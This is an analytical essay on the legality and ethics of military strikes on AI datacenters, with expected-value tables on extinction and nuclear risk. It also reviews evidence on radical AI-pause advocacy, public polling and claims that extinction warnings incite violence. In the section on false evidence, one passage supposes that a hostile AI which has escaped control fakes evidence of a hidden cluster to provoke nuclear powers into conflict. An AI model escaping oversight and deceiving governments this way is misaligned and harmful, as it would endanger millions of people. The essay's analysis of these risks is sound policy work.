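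An army that rents space in a commercial datacenter can turn it into a target. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, the whole facility can qualify as a target if any part of it contributes to military action. The lawyer also said that a military's choice to share servers with civilians may itself raise legal concerns. The attacker must still call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) concluded that the Iranian strikes on datacenters were probably war crimes.

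A datacenter that only trains a company's next model may contribute nothing to military action, and would then be a civilian building no matter how dangerous the model was. To justify an attack on it, advocates of a treaty would have to argue that a possible superintelligence is a kind of weapon. Even the Security Council's approval would not clearly solve this, because it would allow states to use force without changing the rules on what they may hit.

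An attack would also endanger the people inside. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), notes that civilian staff are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and leaves open whether running a datacenter that serves both an army and the public could count as taking part. Israel needed surprise at Osirak, but a treaty coalition would have announced its intentions long before an attack, so the staff could leave and a hospital that kept records there could move them. The owner could also use the warning to copy the model to another site.

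### When a strike could be morally justified

Even if the law allowed a strike, philosophers who write about just wars would ask whether it was necessary, whether it would do more good than harm, whether it was likely to succeed, and whether the government had tried everything else.

The fear of extinction matters most when we weigh the good a strike would do against the harm. Let r be the chance that a datacenter, if left alone, leads to everyone's death, and s the share of that chance that a strike would remove. Let n be the chance that the strike causes a nuclear war, and M the number of people the war would kill. If we count only people alive today and ignore the far fewer deaths in the strike itself, the strike saves lives on average when r × s × 8 billion is greater than n × M. The table assumes that a strike removes half the danger (s = 0.5).

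| Chance that the datacenter causes extinction | Lives a strike saves on average, before counting war deaths | Highest acceptable chance of a war that kills 10 million | Highest acceptable chance of a war that kills 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 4% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 40% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 40 million | Any | 2% |
| 10% | 400 million | Any | 20% |
| 40% | 1.6 billion | Any | 80% |

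People with the same moral views can therefore disagree completely about airstrikes. Someone as pessimistic about AI as Yudkowsky would accept a large risk of nuclear war, but someone who put the danger from AI at 0.1% would accept almost no risk of a war between superpowers.

The first column is about one datacenter, though. A person who thinks AI as a whole has a 10% chance of killing everyone can't use 10% for a building that holds a small fraction of the world's chips. Destroying one site removes hardly any of the danger if a dozen other companies are training similar models, but it may remove most of the danger if every other country has stopped. This is the best moral reason for linking force to a treaty, because the same attack would do far more good with the treaty in place.

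The Osirak strike suggests that attacking a datacenter might also increase the danger. If an attack had a 60% chance of cutting the danger by half and a 40% chance of raising it by half, the expected reduction would be only 10%. The attack would then save a fifth as many lives as the table assumes, and the acceptable risk of war would also fall to a fifth.

Governments frightened enough to risk a nuclear war would have other options, such as imposing sanctions, cutting off the supply of chips, or spending trillions on alignment research. But sanctions often take years to work, and a frontier training run can finish within months. That leaves time for an ultimatum and hard bargaining, but perhaps not much else.

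Fear of running out of time can also weaken the checks on a bad decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to another country's AGI, an AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

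Officials who doubt their estimate of the danger should lower it, but not to zero. If they estimate a 10% danger but think there is an even chance that their whole argument is mistaken, they should use 5%. Errors become much more serious when several governments can act alone. If ten governments each have an independent 5% chance of overestimating the danger of a harmless datacenter badly enough to bomb it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A joint decision would prevent many of these mistakes, but under MIRI's Article XII any member could act on its own judgement.

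The evidence could also be false. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A hostile AI that had already escaped might have a reason to invent evidence of a hidden cluster and let nuclear powers fight over it.

The table also leaves out people not yet born. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than any war that leaves survivors, and a strike could seem justified at almost any probability of extinction. That makes the calculation least trustworthy at the top of the table, because nobody has the evidence to tell a 0.01% chance from no chance.

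### The dispute over nuclear war

In his TIME essay, Yudkowsky asked diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a harsh but defensible summary of that ranking. The article itself was less accurate. Vice wrote that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke countries" that kept doing the research, but he had proposed airstrikes and a willingness to run some risk of a nuclear exchange.

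Two days after the essay, he clarified which weapons he meant and showed how much risk he would accept. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China believed a large GPU cluster might kill everyone, and that Russia was building one. He wrote that it would not be in the three countries' interest to let Russia continue, even if they were certain it would answer an attack with nuclear weapons. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he calls the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the postwar era, and says a conventional missile "will do quite well".

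This answers the charge that he wanted to start a nuclear war, but not Vice's other objection, that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's territory would start a war, "full stop". The TIME essay had accepted the risk of a "shooting conflict", and if two nuclear powers were fighting, one side's promise to use only conventional weapons would not stop the other from using nuclear ones.

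AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and one in two. If bombing a superpower's datacenter carried a one-in-three chance of a war that killed two billion people, the risk of the datacenter causing human extinction would have to be about 17% to justify the strike, even if the strike halved that risk. Only a small minority of experts would put the risk from a single datacenter that high.

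Advanced AI may make such a crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way spies count planes or missiles, so each side may overestimate its chance of winning. One side might go to war without knowing that a cyberattack had already damaged its forces. Governments short of time might also let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

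Other critics doubted that the threat would work. They asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping ordering the United States to close OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes. An American president would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite another ultimatum, and the government would probably hide its datacenters and speed up its research. A demand from a large coalition would be easier to accept if its members had closed their own datacenters first, but a nuclear power that had refused to join might still see the demand as blackmail.

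### The North Korean datacenter

In 2026 Yudkowsky gave a more specific example, in which North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter. He argued that the United States and China should tell North Korea's leaders sincerely that they are terrified and will destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He said they should destroy it if diplomacy failed. He says North Korea is believed to have about 50 nuclear bombs. He does not expect it to reply with nuclear weapons, because "that wouldn't end well for them", but he would accept the risk.

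North Korea is a much easier case than a superpower. China, its main ally, would be one of the countries making the threat, and North Korea would struggle to replace the chips. The Security Council could even make the strike lawful, unless Russia, which signed a defence pact with North Korea in 2024, vetoed it.

Yudkowsky's prediction about retaliation is reasonable but far from certain. North Korea's leaders might mistake the strike for the start of an invasion. A law they adopted in 2022 allows them to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks important strategic sites. They could also do enormous harm without nuclear weapons, because Seoul, a city of more than nine million people, is about 50 kilometres from the border and within range of their artillery.

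Suppose the strike carried a 20% chance of a war that killed five million people, which is an average of one million deaths. If the strike halved the datacenter's chance of causing extinction, it would save more lives than it took, on average, as long as that chance had been more than 1 in 4,000. Many people who worry about AI would say that the risk from a secret project to build superintelligence is far higher than that.

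A secret datacenter might not be very dangerous. A thousand stolen H100s could soon train a model over MIRI's limit, but many existing models already exceed it, and destroying one more would probably save nobody. A hundred thousand chips running a stolen model that could do AI research would be far more dangerous. The danger in the North Korean example depends on what the North Koreans were training, which foreign governments would find very hard to discover.

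Yudkowsky partly avoids this problem by treating an unmonitored site as grounds for force. Foreign governments can more easily tell whether a country has admitted inspectors than what its engineers are doing, and North Korea could end the crisis by letting inspectors in. But under this rule, the United States and China might put Seoul at risk over a harmless datacenter.

He also wants the warning to be blunt. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic language as a sign that it would not fight, and Saddam is thought to have misread the Americans similarly before he invaded Kuwait. Clear warnings would probably prevent some wars, but Saddam went on to ignore the Security Council's public deadline to withdraw from Kuwait, even with a huge army waiting across the border.

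### Research on attacks between the United States and China

Most recent research on preventive attacks concerns the two superpowers and usually examines fear of a rival's power as the motive. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, considers whether AGI could tempt a state to start a war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The paper found that the odds of an attack depend heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI concludes from this that an official who understands how powerful AI might become has more reason to negotiate limits, but also more reason to consider a strike.

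*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how to act against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security in the Obama administration. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that datacenters "can be bombed with conventional munitions" and reports his view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, adds that Stokes considers military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

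Other parts of Stokes's report weaken the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. He also thinks AGI might arrive so gradually that nobody could say when it arrived. He recommends that the United States prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. That would be a far less violent way to counter Chinese dominance than bombing, so bombing could hardly be the last resort. But if the danger is extinction, copying the technology would make it worse, because a second country would then have it.

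According to CNAS, the leaders of the two governments discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Officials could use it to ask about a suspicious datacenter before their government decides whether to attack it.

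## How radical advocacy affects safety research and public support

Some people who want a halt think their demands help more moderate reformers. They argue that a law requiring safety tests looks modest compared with a worldwide ban, and that researchers who once worried about sounding eccentric can talk openly about extinction. Critics think the same demands make the whole field look fanatical, give governments an excuse to restrict protest, and may lead someone to attack a company. Most of the evidence comes from campaigns about the climate and animals, so it may not apply to AI.

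### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call the most extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. The flank can help moderates by making them look reasonable, which is called a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the public blames moderates for what the radicals do. According to Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in 1984. He argued that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations in the 1960s because other Black organisations were more radical.

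Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments. Participants read about two campaign groups, then said how much they supported the second. The first group had either a moderate or a radical aim and used peaceful or radical tactics. The second was always the same moderate group.

In the first experiment, 1,116 people read about animal rights groups. Some read about radical activists who blocked traffic, poured blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. Their support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 among those who read about peaceful tactics. In the second, 1,656 people read about climate groups, and the radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Support for the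 moderates was 73 out of 100 among people who read about radical tactics and 69 among those who read about peaceful ones.

Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). The radical groups themselves lost support, but people's views on the wider cause did not change.

In the experiments, radical tactics raised support for moderate groups, but radical aims did not. This is evidence against the idea that demanding a shutdown makes regulation more popular. MIRI and PauseAI have a radical aim but use lawful methods, so the results suggest they would do little to raise support for moderate groups. Stop AI's blockades might do more. However, the experiments did not test how politicians bargain, and a senator who wants a law requiring AI testing may still find it useful that someone else is demanding a ban.

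Simpson and his co-authors point out that their design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. Opponents of AI regulation often try to persuade people that the moderates and the radicals are the same, which nobody did in the experiments. The public also knows much less about the groups that worry about AI than about large environmental charities.

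### Studies of real climate protests

In November 2022, activists from the British group Just Stop Oil climbed onto gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people for Social Change Lab just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek and colleagues published the results in 2024. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

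The UN climate conference COP27 took place during the same two weeks and may have caused some of this rise. A rough calculation from the survey's averages suggests that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about a third of it, or less than one percentage point. This estimate is uncertain because people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both the protests and the conference. Greater awareness was not associated with more support for climate policies and, if anything, was associated with slightly less.

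Results from other studies conflict on whether moderates benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which a representative sample of 8,001 French adults read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies, and moderates did not benefit.

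By contrast, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports that Nylund and colleagues found no loss of support for the wider cause in two studies, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in Britain. The French sample was more than ten times as large as those two combined, so it was more likely to reveal a small loss.

Readers' political views also matter. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. In months with more coverage of Last Generation, a group that blocked roads, news articles became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, as did comments on left-leaning news sites. Comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. The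 gains did not last. AI campaigners have more to lose from such a split than climate campaigners do, because concern about AI is still common in both major American parties.

Radical groups can also attract attention without getting their message across. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) found that 83% of people in a small survey of 250 had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could state its demand fairly accurately, which was that the government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, yet concern about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign.

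Berglund and colleagues found clearer signs of harm in protest law. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws, which police used mainly against the group. Only 29% of people in a 2023 survey wanted prison sentences for disruptive but nonviolent protest in general, but a majority in another survey approved of the long sentences that Just Stop Oil members had received. An unpopular group can therefore make the public more willing to accept harsh treatment of protesters, and laws passed in response to one group also apply to all others.

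### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Advocates of a halt who reject violence often say that peaceful movements are more likely to succeed. The best-known evidence is Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which compared major campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. It also cites Max Abrahms's finding that terrorist groups achieved their policy aims only 7% of the time.

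The comparison does not fit AI well because the 323 campaigns in the data set were attempts to overthrow a government or free a territory, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). Stephan and Chenoweth distinguish such campaigns from lobbying, elections and lawmaking, which most AI campaigners rely on. Groups may also take up arms where peaceful protest has little chance of working, so part of the gap in success rates may reflect their circumstances rather than their methods.

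Success has also become rarer. Peace Magazine reports Chenoweth's later finding that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth attributes the decline to cleverer governments and to changes in the movements. Peaceful methods still succeeded about four times as often as violent ones, compared with twice as often in the earlier data, so the figures give more reason to avoid violence than to expect protest to succeed.

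One of Stephan and Chenoweth's explanations probably does apply to AI. They argue that officials and soldiers are more willing to change sides when the opposition does not threaten their lives. A halt would be much easier with help from people inside the AI companies, such as those who signed the July 2026 letter about pacing automated research. An attack on an AI office endangers those people. Even if it made a moderate group look better to the public, it could drive away the allies who know most about the technology.

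### What Americans think about AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and they gave similar answers to slightly different questions throughout 2026. The polls in the table come from Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

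| Poll | What it asked about | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | How quickly the use of AI is moving in the United States | About 60% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, February | How quickly AI is advancing | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov, May | How quickly AI is advancing | 71% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, published in October | How quickly AI is developing | 64% | 8% |

The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home happened in April, between the second and third polls. The later results give no sign that it made people want faster AI, though the polls used different wording and none of these questions was about the campaigners. In a YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly.

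In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, included in Our World in Data's comparison of surveys, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can be concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, so this figure doesn't measure how many expect it to happen. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, another survey found that a majority of voters thought superintelligence would be mostly harmful to people.

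These answers do not amount to support for a halt. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a treaty, a law on children's use of chatbots, or more time to retrain for a new job. Pollsters asking about a halt would also have to say what people would give up, because knowing this changes their answers a great deal.

In a Politico poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of people said they would support a new datacenter in their area and 28% said they would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the datacenter added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. The $5 charge alone was enough to put off more than a third of the supporters. The opponents who won November's ballot measures could appeal to voters' worries about their energy bills, but advocates of a halt would be asking voters to accept slower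 medical research and lost income themselves.

### The effect on safety researchers

Safety researchers speak about extinction much more openly than they did before 2023, but it is hard to say how much radical campaigners contributed to this. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that the pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME essay appeared, so public alarm about AI grew at the same time as the campaigning. Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown both concerned the technology, not protests. Radical advocates may still have made it easier for insiders to speak up, but the technology's behaviour seems to have persuaded more of them than any campaign did.

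There is also little sign so far that radicals have discredited the field. AI employees published their letter three months after the attack on Altman's home, and the leaders of several large companies later endorsed a slower pace. More people might have spoken up if the attack hadn't happened.

The attack created extra work for the field. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was time to think about how to stop debates about AI safety from inspiring extremist ideas. Researchers who work on this problem have less time for other work, and some may avoid public debate if interviews about extinction keep leading to questions about firebombs.

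### The charge that warnings incite attacks

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" should "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Feiner reports in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* that Krishnan called the violence "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'" and said that condemning it was not enough. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Fortune (2026) that nobody should be surprised if constant predictions of extinction from Yudkowsky and others push someone to extremes.

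Critics have described some advocates' views inaccurately. The book Krishnan had in mind is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its authors want governments to stop everyone from building it. Krishnan also suggested that advocates had merely called the attack irrational. Yudkowsky does argue mainly that violence would not work, but PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack as wrong. Weiss-Blatt criticised Holly Elmore of PauseAI US for "raising the stakes about doom" but acknowledged that Elmore had never advocated violence.

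Other critics claim that Yudkowsky called for "bombing" or "nuking" datacenters. His TIME essay proposed airstrikes by states against a datacenter that broke a ban, but it used neither word. The nuclear claim has some basis in an earlier remark, in which Yudkowsky imagined a future treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons. He has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it.

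Warnings about extinction probably influenced the man accused of attacking Altman's home, since authorities say he had written about AI's danger to humanity. But influencing an attacker isn't enough to make a warning incitement under American law, which requires that the speaker intend to provoke imminent lawless action and be likely to succeed. Saying that a technology may kill everyone, and that people should therefore ask Congress for a treaty, falls far short of that standard.

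Krishnan may have meant only that advocates share the moral blame. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, replies that this would forbid people to describe a danger because it is large. Mowshowitz argues that people need to hear about it if superintelligence would kill everyone, and that critics who think it would not should explain why. Mowshowitz also quotes another writer who rejects the charge of "stochastic terrorism", the idea that heated speech makes an attack by some unknown person more likely. That writer calls the charge an unfalsifiable way to blame opponents for violence they had nothing to do with.

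Researchers could in principle measure whether certain kinds of speech lead to more attacks, but attacks are so rare that this would be difficult. The better objection to restricting warnings about AI is that millions of people have heard them and almost none have attacked anyone. A rule against any statement that might move one unstable listener to violence would also silence people who warn about pandemics, abortion or war.

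Discouraging warnings of extinction because they might lead to violence would silence AI executives too. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer finds it hollow for Altman to ask people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a decade of such warnings. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also complained about irresponsible talk and said such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). If an advocate's warning makes violence more likely, the same warning from the head of an AI company should do so at least as much, because listeners will assume he knows what he is building.

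### Advice on rhetoric

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, thinks apocalyptic language raises the risk of violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State, for example, used an apocalyptic vision to justify brutality and recruit followers. Abrams advises AI leaders to be open about risks but to base what they say on facts rather than fear.

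Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them are violent, so apocalyptic belief on its own must be a weak predictor of violence. The advice is also hard to follow for a researcher whose honest estimate is frightening. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% can say so calmly, but cannot make it sound harmless without misleading people.

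Mowshowitz, who shares the fear, offers more specific advice. He thinks people should state their estimates plainly, and that those who believe everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so. But he wants people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying after an attack that the companies brought it on themselves. He also urges PauseAI to take the possible effects of its language more seriously. His distinction between predictions and accusations is sensible, because calling a particular person a mass murderer blames them and suggests that hurting them would be justified, while a prediction leaves listeners free to consider what would help.

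Hopelessness may be as dangerous as fear. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), experts warn that the industry can create desperation by describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable. People who expect to lose their livelihoods, and who hear that no vote or law can prevent it, have less reason to rely on either. In the January Fox News poll, 63% of voters already lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

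AI companies are entitled to lobby against regulation, but each time they defeat it, they give campaigners another reason to doubt that peaceful methods can succeed. Companies make this doubt worse when they also praise democracy in public. After the attack, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that people should work within the democratic process. Platformer points out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill, lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm.

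Yudkowsky and MIRI, who advocate a halt, have both written that they will probably fail. If they believe this, they should not hide it, but a frightened reader could easily conclude that there is nothing to lose. Yudkowsky is more careful in his later writing, where he says that a treaty is possible and that violence would make it less likely.

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Feiner that he does not expect extreme rhetoric about AI to end. He suggests that politicians reduce the tension by preparing for the changes AI may bring, such as by better supporting people who lose their jobs. This would not reassure anyone who fears extinction, but it could help those who are angry for other reasons, including the people on Instagram and TikTok who cheered the attack on Altman's home.
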